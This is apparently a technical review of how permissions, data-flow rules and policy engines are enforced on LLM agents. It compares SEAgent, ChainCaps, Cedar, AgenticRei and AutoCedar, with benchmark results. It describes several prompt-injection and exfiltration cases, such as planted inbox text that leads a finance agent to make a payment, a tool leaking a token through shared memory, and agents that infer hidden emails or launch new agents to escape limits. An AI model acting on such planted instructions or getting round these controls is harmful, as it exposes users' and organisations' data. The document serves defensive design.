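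A second phase of DSCC tracks the data an agent reads. In one example, an agent queries employee salaries and then tries to upload a file to the cloud. The salary data raises the classification of the whole session, so DSCC blocks the upload and ends the session. This check is more precise because it depends on the data the agent read rather than the most sensitive data its tools might handle. But under the catalog's labels, the first phase would already have refused that session, since it includes a Confidential database tool and an outbound upload tool. The first phase would also have refused a companion example in which an agent reads only public material and posts a summary to Slack. The second phase can make the system more precise only if the first phase allows such sessions to begin.

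### Rules about paths between tools

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more selective system, SEAgent, which builds a graph as the agent works. The nodes are users, agents, tools and databases, and an arrow shows that information passed from one to another. Rules then forbid certain paths through the graph.

Each rule states an action (allow, deny or ask the user), a path, and conditions on the labels of the nodes along the path. One of Ji and colleagues' rules denies any path from a tool that returns personal, highly sensitive data to the send_email tool, whatever lies in between. That rule would stop the salary report. Another denies any path from an untrusted outside source to a tool that changes or runs something important.

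The important difference between SEAgent and ChainCaps is how they handle a path nobody foresaw. SEAgent tries the most specific rules first, applies the first one that matches, and allows the call if none does. The email rule names only send_email, so on its own it wouldn't stop the assistant from posting the salary summary to a public chat channel. A ChainCaps budget lists the permitted sinks, so the proxy would block the post unless someone had added the channel to the list. SEAgent's default makes it easier to adopt, but someone has to update its rules to cover each new way data can leave.

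SEAgent also gives each tool fixed labels. The assistant's read_file tool opens both salary files and lunch menus, and one label has to cover both. If the label is "personal", the assistant can't email the lunch menu, and if it is "general", the rule doesn't protect the salaries. ChainCaps avoids this because it can give each source its own budget.

With only four main rules, SEAgent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.1% to zero. It also blocked every attack in InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions. On a set of ordinary tasks, it blocked none that used one or two tools and 5.1% of those that used three or more. The wrongly blocked tasks fell into two cases, in which the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labeling Wikipedia as trusted, which would let these tasks through but would also mean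 trusting a site that almost anyone can edit.

### Manifests that are wrong and flows that nobody sees

All of these systems depend on someone describing the tools and data correctly, and a tool's own description is a poor basis for this. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found a mismatch between the description and the code of MCP tools in 10% to 13% of cases. It gives the example of a weather tool that also reads a file of passwords and sends it out with each request. If the manifest lists only the weather forecast, a monitor can apply its rules correctly and still let the passwords out. The risk of such a mistake grows with the number of tools an organization uses.

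Even accurate manifests don't help if data moves through a channel the monitor doesn't inspect. In another example from Santra and colleagues, a news tool stores its secret access token in memory it shares with a second tool, which saves the user's preferences to an outside service. When the second tool runs, it sends that service everything in the shared memory, including the token. The token never appears in the agent's tool calls or their results, so a proxy that inspects only those can't track it.

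Santra and colleagues look for such paths by analyzing the tools' code before deployment. In 43 real agents, they found 123 paths that could run code or expose credentials, and checked each by hand. Code analysis doesn't work for a remote service whose code is unavailable. For shell commands and scripts, Jiang and colleagues propose monitoring at the operating-system or network level, where the effects are visible even if the proxy misses them.

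If a monitor can't detect whether data flowed from one tool call to another, it has to treat the calls as if it did in order to stop sequences that break a policy. This also blocks more legitimate work.

### Letting restricted data out

Sometimes the company wants to release something based on restricted data. The average salary across 400 employees may be fit to publish, although the average for a department of one is not. Under intersection, both averages keep the spreadsheet's restrictions permanently, because anything calculated from the payroll is restricted as tightly as a copy of it. Somebody has to decide to lift the restrictions, which is called declassification. The monitor can't make that decision from the labels, because it depends on what the data reveals.

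ChainCaps handles this with signed tokens. Each token permits one sink request for data with one specific history, and works only once. A token for this month's average therefore can't release next month's, or the spreadsheet itself. The non-amplification theorem covers only calls made without a token, so the safety of calls made with one depends on the judgment of whoever issued it.

SEAgent's "always allow this pattern" option is much looser. When a rule requires the user's approval for a path, the user can choose this option to create a permanent exception that takes priority over other rules. A user who chooses it when emailing one harmless average from the salary file could also be approving every later email that follows the same path from that file to the mailbox.

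Fides can label a value as only a yes or a no, and a policy may release such a value because it carries little information. But an agent that repeatedly asks whether a salary is above the midpoint of the remaining range can find any whole-dollar salary up to about a million dollars in 20 questions, since 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. A policy that accepts any single yes or no therefore needs a limit on how many the agent may release.

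Costa and colleagues also consider enforcing only their first rule, which requires trusted influences, without the rule about permitted readers. Confidential data can then leave only when no untrusted text affected the decision, so they argue that the release can be assumed to be intentional. This works against attackers, but the manager who asked for the salary report is trusted and did intend to send it. The manager may not have noticed that one department has a single employee. Personnel would be more likely to notice, but they don't review the report if the manager can approve its release alone.

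## Permissions drawn from several owners, users and agents

An employee who may not open salary files might ask the office assistant what a colleague earns. The assistant acts on the employee's behalf but uses authority that the personnel department granted it. The policy engine allows the call because the request names the assistant as the principal and a rule permits the assistant to read the file.

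### The compiler that overwrote the billing records

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an early case at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Its compiler recorded statistics about which language features people used. To let it write the statistics file, the staff gave it permission to write any file in its directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The compiler had permission to write there, so it replaced the billing records with debugging output.

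Hardy explains why simple checks didn't help. The compiler couldn't refuse every file in that directory, because some users might have legitimate access to it. Refusing only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. The underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its license and its user, and couldn't specify which one to use. The staff added a command that let a program "switch hats" between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two hats.

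Hardy's preferred solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorizes its holder to use it. The compiler holds a capability for the statistics file, and the user supplies one for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file cannot supply a capability for it.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines a confused deputy by four conditions:

1. The user lacks a certain privilege.
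2. The deputy has it.
3. The user sends the deputy a request.
4. As a consequence, the deputy uses the privilege.

The salary question meets all four conditions, but so does the compiler's routine update of the statistics file, which users weren't supposed to write to directly. A deputy is often useful because it can do something its user can't, so these conditions alone don't distinguish a service from an abuse. The difference depends on what the deputy was given its authority to do.

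The programmer of a compiler can decide in advance which capability to use for each file. In an agent, the model makes that choice while it works, after reading the user's request, documents and tool results together. Surapani and colleagues point out that one of those documents may contain an attacker's request. They favor capabilities but found no agent framework that enforces them all the way from the user to the tool.

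### Union or intersection

Let *A* be the set of requests that the assistant's own permissions allow, and *U* the set that the employee's permissions allow. An engine could let the assistant make any request in the union *A* ∪ *U*, or only those in the intersection *A* ∩ *U*.

| Request | Assistant's own permission | Employee's permission | Union | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the staff handbook | Yes | Yes | Allow | Allow |
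| Read a colleague's salary | Yes | No | Allow (unwanted) | Refuse |
| Read the employee's medical claim | No | Yes | Allow (unwanted) | Refuse |
| Write to the assistant's activity log | Yes | No | Allow | Refuse (unwanted) |

The union exposes the colleague's salary and gives the assistant access to medical claims that the company had withheld from it. The intersection prevents both but also blocks access to the activity log, which plays the same role as the compiler's statistics file. A practical policy can apply the intersection to work done for the employee and separately permit a short list of housekeeping actions under the assistant's own authority.

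*SARC* (2026) distinguishes any-of authority, where one qualified person's approval is enough, from all-of authority, where everyone required must agree. A purchase, for example, may need the requester's authorization, the manager's approval and the finance department's release of funds. The paper warns against software that silently defaults to any-of authority, because it will act before everyone who has to agree has done so.

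Limiting an agent to the intersection of its own and its user's permissions can still expose data to people who aren't allowed to see it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. The officer and the agent are allowed to see salary data, but other members of the channel are not. The intersection allows the agent to look up salaries, and its answer then reaches everyone in the channel. OAuth was designed for software acting on behalf of one person, and the paper finds no standard method for limiting an agent to the permissions that all the channel's members share.

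Intersecting the manager's permissions with the assistant's doesn't stop the salary report either if the manager is allowed to both open the spreadsheet and email the outside list. Every call is then within both sets of permissions.

### Passing authority along a chain

Agents also delegate to other agents. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user authorizes an agent to summarize invoices from an inbox. One message contains planted text asking for a payment. The agent passes the instruction, but not the read-only restriction, to a second agent that handles finance. The second agent has a valid credential for payments, so the payment goes through.

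Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, propose checking each action against both the agent's own identity and the authority delegated to it, on top of the organization's existing rules. Delegated authority can carry conditions, such as letting an email agent read a mailbox only from inside the company network. It must also narrow along the chain. If *D*ₖ is the set of requests delegated to the *k*th agent, then

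*D*ₖ₊₁ ⊆ *D*ₖ.

The finance agent could then at most read invoices, even though it has its own right to make payments. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that cryptographic credentials can stop an agent from passing on more permissions than it received, but a model may still choose the original scope. If that scope is too broad, the chain can satisfy the formula at every step and still grant too much access.

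*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a variant in which an agent that lacks a permission launches a new agent that has it. Narrowing permissions at each delegation helps here only if the system treats the launch as a delegation. If the new agent starts with its own permissions instead, the first agent can use it to get around its limits.

### Joining two secure systems

Two organizations can each have sound access rules and still create a forbidden access by connecting their systems. In *The Complexity and Composability of Secure Interoperation*, Gong and Qian set two principles for such connections. The principle of autonomy requires that any access permitted within one system remain permitted after the connection. The principle of security requires that any access forbidden within one system remain forbidden, whether direct or indirect.

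In one example, a corporation buys a research organization. An arrow from one person to another means that the first may read the second's files.

- Research organization: Alice → Bob
- Corporation: Diana → Charles
- Added after the purchase: Charles → Alice and Bob → Diana

Alice supervises Bob, and Diana is Charles's secretary. Each new arrow connects people in different organizations, so neither organization's old rules forbid it. Together, though, they complete the chain

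Bob → Diana → Charles → Alice.

Bob can now reach Alice's files through Diana and Charles, even though the research organization had forbidden this. In the model, anyone who can read Diana's files can obtain whatever Diana can read. This assumption is pessimistic for a careful secretary but realistic for an agent that copies what it reads into a shared folder.

A program can check a proposed connection fairly easily by finding every pair of people linked by a chain of arrows and looking for any pair that the original systems kept apart. The time this takes grows no faster than the cube of the number of people.

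Choosing which connections to keep is much harder. Suppose Charles has a second assistant, Omar, who may also read Charles's files, and the corporation wants Bob to read Omar's files. If an administrator approves Charles → Alice first, both Bob → Diana and Bob → Omar become unsafe, so only one of the three connections can be kept. If the administrator rejects Charles → Alice, the other two can both be kept. Adding safe connections one at a time always produces a secure set, but not necessarily the largest one.

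Gong and Qian prove that finding the largest secure set of connections is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time bounded by a polynomial in the problem's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even guarantee an answer within a fixed number of connections of the best one. Gong and Qian (1996) add in *Computational issues in secure interoperation* that the problem is undecidable in a general setting, so no algorithm can solve every case.

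Security also depends on how the systems are connected. If they form a tree, such as a central hub with branches, the whole network is secure as long as every pair of neighbors is secure. A ring can be insecure even when every pair is secure. Suppose a company lets Ann read Ben's files but doesn't let Ben read Ann's. Ben may read a supplier's files, the supplier may read an auditor's, and the auditor may read Ann's. Any two of these three organizations are secure together, but connecting all three lets Ben reach Ann's files through the supplier and the auditor.

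The principle of security covers only pairs of people within one original system, so it does not stop an outside subscriber from reaching a personnel file in another system. An administrator can add that access to a list of restricted accesses, but in Gong and Qian's basic model the list bans only direct access. It would not stop the salary report from reaching the subscribers indirectly, through the assistant.

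### When one authority overrules another

When authorities conflict, one is sometimes meant to prevail. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticRei, a prototype that checks agents' tool calls and messages against rules written in Rei, a deontic policy language. In one of its examples, an organization prohibits every agent from exporting regulated datasets, but another rule permits the export if the agent presents a credential from a particular compliance authority. A priority rule makes this permission override the prohibition when both match.

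That priority rule can permit far more than intended. In the policy as printed, the permission requires a regulated dataset and a credential from the right issuer, but it doesn't check what the credential is for. Suppose the compliance department gives the office assistant a credential for sending payroll data to the tax office. The same credential would also let the assistant export the salary files to the outside list, or any other regulated dataset to anyone. The organization's prohibition still matches, but the priority rule overrides it.

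Whoever writes the permission can avoid this by making it also check the dataset, the recipient and the expiry date. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that Rei lacks a way to check policies for conflicts before use. Their prototype only simulates credential checks, by comparing the issuer's name with a trusted list, and doesn't yet verify signatures.

AgenticRei can attach an obligation to a permission. For example, an agent may install software on a managed computer but must then notify the chief information security officer. The system registers the obligation with a deadline and raises an alert if the agent misses the deadline. A dispensation waives an obligation. In a banking example, a payments agent must report certain transactions to the US financial-crimes authority unless the other party belongs to an exempt class.

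Obligations can control what happens after a permitted call, but they don't prevent the call. The software is already installed when the deadline for the notification passes. The agent also needs permission to fulfill an obligation. The printed software policy permits the installation and denies everything it doesn't mention, including the notification. Unless another policy permits the notification, the agent is obliged to do something that the engine blocks. This can't happen in standard deontic logic, where everything obligatory is also permitted.

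### What Cedar and Rego can express

Joshi and colleagues claim that engines such as Cedar and Open Policy Agent (whose rule language is Rego) mostly can't express constraints like these. They call the export policy "inexpressible in a flat-list engine", partly because a priority rule resolves the conflict and partly because the policy itself specifies the trusted issuer.

The export decision is easy to reproduce in Cedar. Let *R* be the set of requests to export regulated data, and *C* the set of requests that carry a credential from the compliance authority. One rule permits *R* ∩ *C*, and another forbids *R* \ *C*, which in Cedar means forbidding the export "unless" the credential is present. Since Cedar allows whatever a permit matches and no forbid does, the result is

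(*R* ∩ *C*) \ (*R* \ *C*) = *R* ∩ *C*.

AgenticRei allows the same exports. Both Cedar rules can name the issuer if a trusted program verifies the credential and adds the issuer to the request.

The two policies differ in who can change them. In Cedar, the exception has to be part of the organization's prohibition, so whoever controls that rule controls the exception. In Rei, someone can add a permission and a priority rule without changing the prohibition. This is convenient when several authorities write rules, but you can no longer tell what the prohibition prevents by reading it alone.

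The claim about obligations is stronger. Cedar only allows or denies a request and has no built-in way to track a duty, though a program around it can add that tracking. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) annotate Cedar rules with an approver and a time limit, and a separate program acts on these annotations. Rego can return structured data, including a list of duties, but it also leaves the tracking to other software. AgenticRei includes software for tracking duties as part of the system.

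Joshi and colleagues also say that a Cedar policy author has to list every type of protected health record, whereas one Rei prohibition can cover a whole class and its subclasses. But Cedar groups can contain other groups, so a rule about a "protected health information" group can cover a "genetic tests" group inside it. Someone has to maintain these groups, as they would Rei's classes. Rei supports richer reasoning about classes, but this example doesn't require it.

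### A ceiling set by the data's owner

Millstone and colleagues give the parties unequal powers. In their design, Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement, the owner of a data source writes an owner policy, and only that policy can create a grant. Whoever sets up an agent can write an agent policy, which can only narrow the grant. If *T*(*S*) is the set of exchanges that owner policy *S* allows, and *T*(*S*, *P*) the set that remains after adding agent policy *P*, then

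*T*(*S*, *P*) ⊆ *T*(*S*).

The software sits between the agent and its tools and can permit a call, deny it or hold it for someone's approval. It can also change what passes through. In one example, the owner's policy lets an agent list a project's issues and see certain fields. The agent policy limits the list to one team and 100 records, and allows its own set of fields. The agent receives only records that meet both policies' conditions, up to the lower limit, with only the fields that both allow.

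Millstone and colleagues prove that the order in which rules match doesn't affect the combined policy, and that adding a restriction never widens it. Both results depend on several conditions:

- The platform, not the agent, identifies which agent is calling, and every request and response passes through the software.
- A call needs a matching owner permit, and the policies, data descriptions and credentials stay fixed during the comparison.
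- The software joins the agent's search filter to the policy's filter with "and", or refuses the search if it can't.
- Removing a field from an update leaves the stored value unchanged.
- Outside facts stay fixed during a decision, and a held call has no effect until someone approves it.

The no-widening result doesn't cover adding another permit to the same policy. Permits in the owner policy still add up, as elsewhere in Cedar, so two people who share control of it can together grant something neither intended. The results also apply to only one call at a time, so they don't rule out a sequence of calls like the salary report.

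The evaluation used 71 tasks on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems for tracking work. Millstone and colleagues ran each task three times under 17 combinations of model and protection, or 3,621 trials in total. In the main comparison, which covered four models, every agent received six written rules about handling data and ran with or without the enforcement software. A trial counted as a trace failure if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change went through.

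| Outcome | Written rules only | Written rules and enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Trace failure | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Forbidden change went through | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful completion | 22.0% | 58.9% |

A language model judged whether each agent had fulfilled its task. Fulfillment fell partly by design, because the policy was supposed to deny ten of the 71 tasks and hold two for approval, and the judge counted these as unfulfilled. Safe and useful completion rose because many of the tasks that agents completed without enforcement had exposed protected data. When Millstone and colleagues weighted each family of similar tasks equally, the improvement was smaller, at 21.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 35.2).

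The written rules alone mostly affected what agents reported. Exact disclosures in the final answer fell from 27.5% without the rules to 3.7% with them, but protected data still reached the model about as often.

Removing a field can't prevent two kinds of leak. In four of the experiment's trials, agents with enforcement worked out a hidden email address from a person's name and the company's usual address format. Another agent searched on the hidden email field and reported how many records matched, which revealed facts about the addresses without displaying any.

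The authors work for Redpanda, which sells agent software that includes a production version of this design. They tested a simpler prototype, on tasks chosen so that the policy would usually need to intervene. Only five of the 71 tasks were meant to pass through unchanged, so the results provide little evidence of how often enforcement would disrupt ordinary work.

### Two agents that can each do half

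Separation of duty is an old precaution against giving one person too much power. For example, the person who requests a payment may not also approve it. A company could apply the same idea by splitting the office assistant into two agents. The first reads salary files and writes summaries to a shared folder. The second reads the folder and emails reports to the outside list. Neither agent can publish the payroll alone, but the second can email out any salary data that the first writes to the folder.

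Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a graph for finding such combinations before agents start work. Each agent is a point, and an arrow from one to another means that the first could influence the second. Two conditions must hold for an arrow:

1. The first agent can write something that the second can read, or the two can exchange messages.
2. Their permissions reach far enough apart in the organization to meet or exceed a threshold that the company sets.

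Parisel measures the distance between two resources on a tree of divisions, departments and resources. If the smallest unit containing both is *D* levels below the top, their distance is 2^−(2*D*+1), multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2 for sensitivity. In his example, the smallest unit containing both finance and engineering is one level below the top (*D* = 1) and the factor is 1.75, so the distance is 1.75/8 = 0.21875, which is also the threshold he sets.

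In one pair from the example, a requesting agent writes evidence to a review queue, and a deciding agent reads it and writes a decision that can release a protected item to the requesting agent. Each agent stays within its own limit, but the requesting agent can influence the approval it needs. Parisel's analysis flags this pair. It separately reports a single agent that can approve its own access as a separation-of-duty concern.

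Parisel's definitions would miss the possible leak in the divided office assistant. When two agents share a resource, Parisel compares only what the first can write with what the second can read. Here both are the same folder, so the distance is zero and the graph has no arrow at any threshold above zero. If the agents could also message each other, he would compare all their permissions, including the salary files and the mailing list, and an arrow could appear, although the leak is possible with or without messages.

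Parisel's graph measures how a company has configured its agents, not observed harm. He says an arrow doesn't show that data flowed or that one agent commanded another, and he reports no trials.

In *Deny Without Disabling*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when several agents each hold part of a protected record. Each part passed a check for the complete record, but another agent could join the parts and propose sending the result to a forbidden destination. Checking the parts separately let through 413 of 480 forbidden actions, while checking them together stopped all 480. Both methods completed 459 of 480 authorized actions. The researchers built these cases to isolate the problem, so the figures don't estimate how common it is. When models wrote the messages themselves, the forbidden record was recovered in only 3 of 60 cases.

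To check the parts together, the software must also recognize that they belong together. In another test, where up to 15 agents each held a part, it failed to identify the record in 19 of 168 cases, even though every part was available. The software allowed actions on records it couldn't identify.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) instead limits what a session may combine. For example, a session that has handled untrusted input and sensitive data can't also gain a channel to the outside. Agents launched during the session inherit its history, but the history doesn't follow data to an unrelated agent. If personnel runs the first half of the office assistant and communications runs the second, the summary in the shared folder arrives without the first half's history.

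## Turning plain-language permissions into rules

Most people who decide what an agent may do write their decisions in ordinary sentences rather than in Cedar, and an engineer or a language model turns those sentences into rules. Suppose a manager writes, "The assistant may email or archive reports for managers." This supports at least six different policies, even though it sounds clear.

### Six policies for one sentence

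"For managers" could tell us who receives the reports, who asks the assistant to handle them, or whom the reports' authors were writing for. If it means that managers do the asking, the rule in Cedar looks roughly like this:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"office-assistant",
  action in [Action::"email", Action::"archive"],
  resource is Report
)
when { context.requester.isManager };
```

If it describes the reports' intended readers, the last line becomes `when { resource.audience == "managers" }`. If it describes recipients, the author needs separate permits for emailing managers and for archiving, because archiving a report involves no recipient. The sentence doesn't indicate what should limit archiving, and the table is based on the assumption that archiving is unrestricted.

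| Request | Managers receive | Managers ask | Reports written for managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager asks the assistant to email the all-staff sales report to the outside list | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
| A clerk asks it to email the sales report to a manager | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| A clerk asks it to email a management report to another clerk | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |
| A clerk asks it to archive the sales report | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
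| A manager asks it to email a management report to another manager | Allow | Allow | Allow |

The three versions agree only on the last request. If three departments each translated the sentence differently and loaded their permits into one Cedar engine, the permits would add up and the assistant could make all five requests, even though no single version allows more than three.

The word "or" doubles the number of policies the sentence could express. Suppose the assistant has emailed the management report and a manager then asks it to archive it. If the sentence allows both actions, the rule above is enough. If it allows only one, the engine needs a record of the email. The pair of Dogwood rules that AWS uses for mutually exclusive actions would enforce this limit, but each rule should also compare report numbers. Otherwise, emailing one report would stop the assistant from archiving any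 other until the time window ends.

### Whether language models infer a free choice

A model that translates the sentence has to decide whether "email or archive" permits each action. Under the free choice principle, it does. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* tests this inference and nine others, with 20 problems for each. A model reads two statements, such as "You may have cake or fruit" and "You may have cake", and answers "yes", "no" or "undetermined" to whether the second follows from the first. For free choice, the researchers treat "yes" as the everyday answer, although standard deontic logic doesn't support it.

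They compared four reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, with three models without this training, and ran every test three times. The table also gives the scores for Ross's inference, from "you ought to do A" to "you ought to do A or B". The everyday answer to whether the second follows from the first is "no".

| Models | Everyday answer on free choice | Everyday answer on Ross's inference |
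|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 36.3% | 12.5% |
| Other models, told to reason step by step | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Other models, answering directly | 95.0% | 3.3% |

The reasoning models mostly followed textbook logic, even where it departs from ordinary speech. The models that answered directly did much better on free choice but almost never rejected Ross's inference. A model that accepts both inferences risks a version of the permission explosion, in which "you ought to recycle the bottle" leads to "you may incinerate it at home". The researchers tested each inference separately, so it isn't clear whether any model would draw that conclusion.

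The prompt's instructions strongly affected the model's answers. On the six kinds of inference where everyday and formal answers differ, the Qwen reasoning model gave the everyday answer 27.5% of the time. This rose to 75.6% when the prompt asked for what people would naturally infer, and fell to 0.3% when it asked for strict formal logic. Telling a model to be rigorous when it writes policies might therefore make it less likely to capture what the manager meant.

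These scores are weak evidence of how well a model would write a policy, because no model in the study wrote one. A model could deny that "you may email" follows and still write a permit listing both actions, and Cedar would then allow either action. All the models had open weights, and none was among today's strongest. Specialists in logic decided which answers counted as the everyday ones, without surveying ordinary speakers.

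The expected answer to every free choice problem was also "yes", so a model that always said "yes" would score 100%. A policy writer has to notice when a sentence doesn't settle which option is permitted, as when the speaker adds "but I don't know which", but most of the models rarely answered "undetermined".

### From English to Cedar in AgentCore

Amazon's AgentCore turns English into Cedar, a feature that AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced in March 2026. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains the process:

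1. An administrator describes which tools the agent may call and under what conditions.
2. A language model translates the description into Cedar.
3. A program builds a schema from the tools' MCP descriptions, and Cedar's validator checks that the policy refers only to tools and arguments that exist.
4. An analyzer treats each policy as a mathematical formula and looks for policies that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions.
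5. Any errors go back to the model, which corrects the policy.

In one of AWS's examples, a refund policy requires a customer's tier to be Gold and Platinum, though the author meant "or". A customer can't be in both tiers, so the policy never allows a refund, and the analyzer reports the problem. The analyzer would miss the same mistake in the manager's sentence. Many requests can satisfy a rule that requires a manager to ask for the report and a manager to receive it, so the rule contains no contradiction, and the analyzer can't determine which condition the author meant.

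AgentCore returns one or more candidate policies with its findings and keeps them for a week so someone can review them, according to AWS's *PolicyGeneration*. When a developer adds a policy directly to an engine, AgentCore can also check it together with the policies already there. This check for overly permissive or ineffective policies runs only in a strict validation mode, according to AWS's *Policy create and update*.

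AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* advises against writing "Allow when A or B and C", because the grouping is unclear. The manager's sentence has the same problem. It could mean "(email or archive) for managers" or "email, or (archive for managers)". If "for managers" describes who is making the request, the first grouping blocks a clerk's request to email a report and the second allows it.

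For Dogwood, the model first splits a document into single rules and sets aside any the engine can't enforce, such as an instruction to remove a Social Security number from a note. It translates the rest, and Dogwood's compiler checks the results. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns about ambiguous wording. For example, "No more than three transfers per hour" could limit each caller or each account, and "transferred" may or may not include failed attempts.

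One of AWS's translations shows how a rule that is correct alone can fail when combined with others. A bank's document prohibits its agent from initiating a transfer unless it has verified the caller's identity for that account within the previous 15 minutes. The model turned this prohibition into a permit for transfers that follow a recent verification, which works as long as no other rule permits transfers. If the document also allowed the agent to move up to $100 between a customer's own accounts, and the model wrote a second permit for this, the agent could make those transfers without verifying the caller. A forbid rule with an "unless" clause would have applied the identity check to both kinds of transfer.

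AWS recommends forbid rules for restrictions that nothing should override, but the plain-language sentence the model turns into a rule doesn't show whether another permit exists. AWS also acknowledges that validation can't confirm that a policy does what its author intended, and leaves that judgment to the document's owner.

### AutoCedar: agreeing on the target first

*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that settles what plain-language permissions mean before a model writes the policy. In the paper's example, a musician shares an album through a web app. Band members and the producer may download tracks, nobody may download a track under embargo, and fans may stream a track after its release.

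The sentence "The producer may also download any track" could give the producer a separate right to download, or it could narrow the band's right so that only a band member who is the producer may download. AutoCedar has a model record its reading in an "intent map", which lists the ways to get permission for each action and the conditions for each way. A reviewer, who can be a person or another model, approves or rejects the map. The model then writes each condition as a short piece of Cedar, and the reviewer judges each piece separately, next to the sentences it comes from. If the document doesn't make clear whether its list of permitted cases is complete, AutoCedar asks the reviewer.

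An ordinary program uses the approved pieces to calculate a target. The target has a floor *L*, the requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling *U*, the widest set it may allow. If *A*(*P*) is the set of requests that policy *P* allows for an action, *P* passes when

*L* ⊆ *A*(*P*) ⊆ *U*.

If the document lists every permitted case, *L* and *U* are the same and the policy has to match them exactly.

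A model now writes the full policy, and the solver behind Cedar's checks compares it with the target. If the policy fails, AutoCedar sends the model a counterexample, if one exists, and an instruction to tighten or loosen the policy. Vatsa and colleagues demonstrated this by deleting the embargo rule from a finished policy. The solver found a request in which the producer downloads an embargoed track, and AutoCedar returned an instruction to tighten the conditions. The model can revise its policy up to a set limit, 20 times by default, but it can't change the target.

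AutoCedar produced a passing policy for all 221 tasks that came with a target, with both GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. On 100 of these tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 85 when given only the schema and the description, 94 when it could retry with the verifier's raw messages, and all 100 with AutoCedar's messages. These tests show that the loop can reach a given target, but not that AutoCedar can derive the right target from English. Two other experiments tested that by comparing AutoCedar with the same model writing policies directly.

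| Test | AutoCedar | Direct generation |
|---|---|---|
| Policies that allow exactly the same requests as a hidden reference policy | 178 of 200 | 132 of 200 |
| Requests from real requirements documents that the generated schema can express | 270 of 316 | 253 of 316 |
| Correct decisions on those requests | 268 of 270 | 109 of 253 |

Much of the gap in the last row comes from one set of healthcare requirements, where direct generation decided only 51 of 189 requests correctly. On the other two sets, it got 58 of 64 right.

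AutoCedar finished 197 of the 200 policies in the reference test, and every one met its own target. Nineteen still differed from the reference because the target was wrong. In 17 of these, the target's floor, which sets the minimum a policy must allow, included something that the reference denied. About 9% of the finished policies therefore passed the solver's check with an unwanted permission.

The album example has a similar flaw. The approved condition for the producer checks only whether the user is marked as a producer, so any producer on the app can download this album. The policy still passed all seven checks. Vatsa and colleagues use this case to show how a reviewer could later correct one condition without revisiting the others.

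Vatsa and colleagues haven't yet tested AutoCedar with people approving the pieces. The 89% figure may also be optimistic, because a language model wrote the reference test's requirements from structured specifications, which made them more explicit than real documents. Still, a reviewer who sees "the requester is a manager" beside the manager's sentence has a fair chance of noticing a misreading. AgentCore's analyzer, by contrast, checks for general faults such as contradictions and has no approved target to check against.

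### Sixty manifests that all have to be right

Writing a tool manifest also means turning plain language into rules. Someone reads the tool's description and the company's policy, then declares where the tool's output may go. ChainCaps, which limits the sinks that data may reach, blocked far fewer attacks when its manifests were poor. In *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability*, Karunanithi (2026) examines how such errors affect a whole catalog of tools.

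Suppose a company has *M* tools that read confidential data, and a separate decision sets the limits for each. Each decision has probability *p* of wrongly letting the data leave the company.

1. A single decision is right with probability 1 − *p*.
2. If the errors are independent, all *M* decisions are right with probability (1 − *p*)^*M*.
3. At least one is wrong, leaving an open path, with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*.

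With *p* = 0.08 and *M* = 60, the chance of an open path is 1 − 0.92⁶⁰ ≈ 0.993. The manifests would block 92% of attacks in a test that tries to steal data through each tool in turn, yet about 99 in 100 such catalogs would have an open path. Keeping that chance to 5% would require an error rate below 0.09% for each decision.

Narrowing composition doesn't help here, because ChainCaps can't detect that a tool's initial permission was too wide. Karunanithi ran simulated catalogs of 200 tools, 60 of them confidential sources, through ChainCaps and found an open path in 99.4% of the catalogs. A second system, OpenAPPA, made the same decision as ChainCaps on every path in the simulated catalogs that Karunanithi ran through both.

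Errors often aren't independent, because someone who misunderstands the policy is likely to repeat the mistake. In the extreme case, one decision covers all 60 tools, and the catalog has an 8% chance of being open. The average error rate, and so the share of attacks blocked, is unchanged. If three decisions cover 20 tools each, the chance is 1 − 0.92³, or about 22%. Correlation concentrates the same number of errors in fewer catalogs, so more catalogs have no errors and the rest have more errors each.

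To see how errors cluster in practice, Karunanithi had fifteen language models write manifests for 28 tools, including 19 that read sensitive data. Twelve were small models that run on local machines, and three were recent Claude models. Each model wrote the manifests twice, once from the tools' descriptions alone and once from the descriptions and the organization's written policy.

| Errors in decisions about sensitive tools | Without the written policy | With the written policy |
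|---|---|---|
| All fifteen models: allowed too much | 182 of 285 | 99 of 285 |
| All fifteen models: left out an allowed destination | 114 of 285 | 28 of 285 |
| All fifteen models: allowed sending to any network address | 23 of 285 | 24 of 285 |
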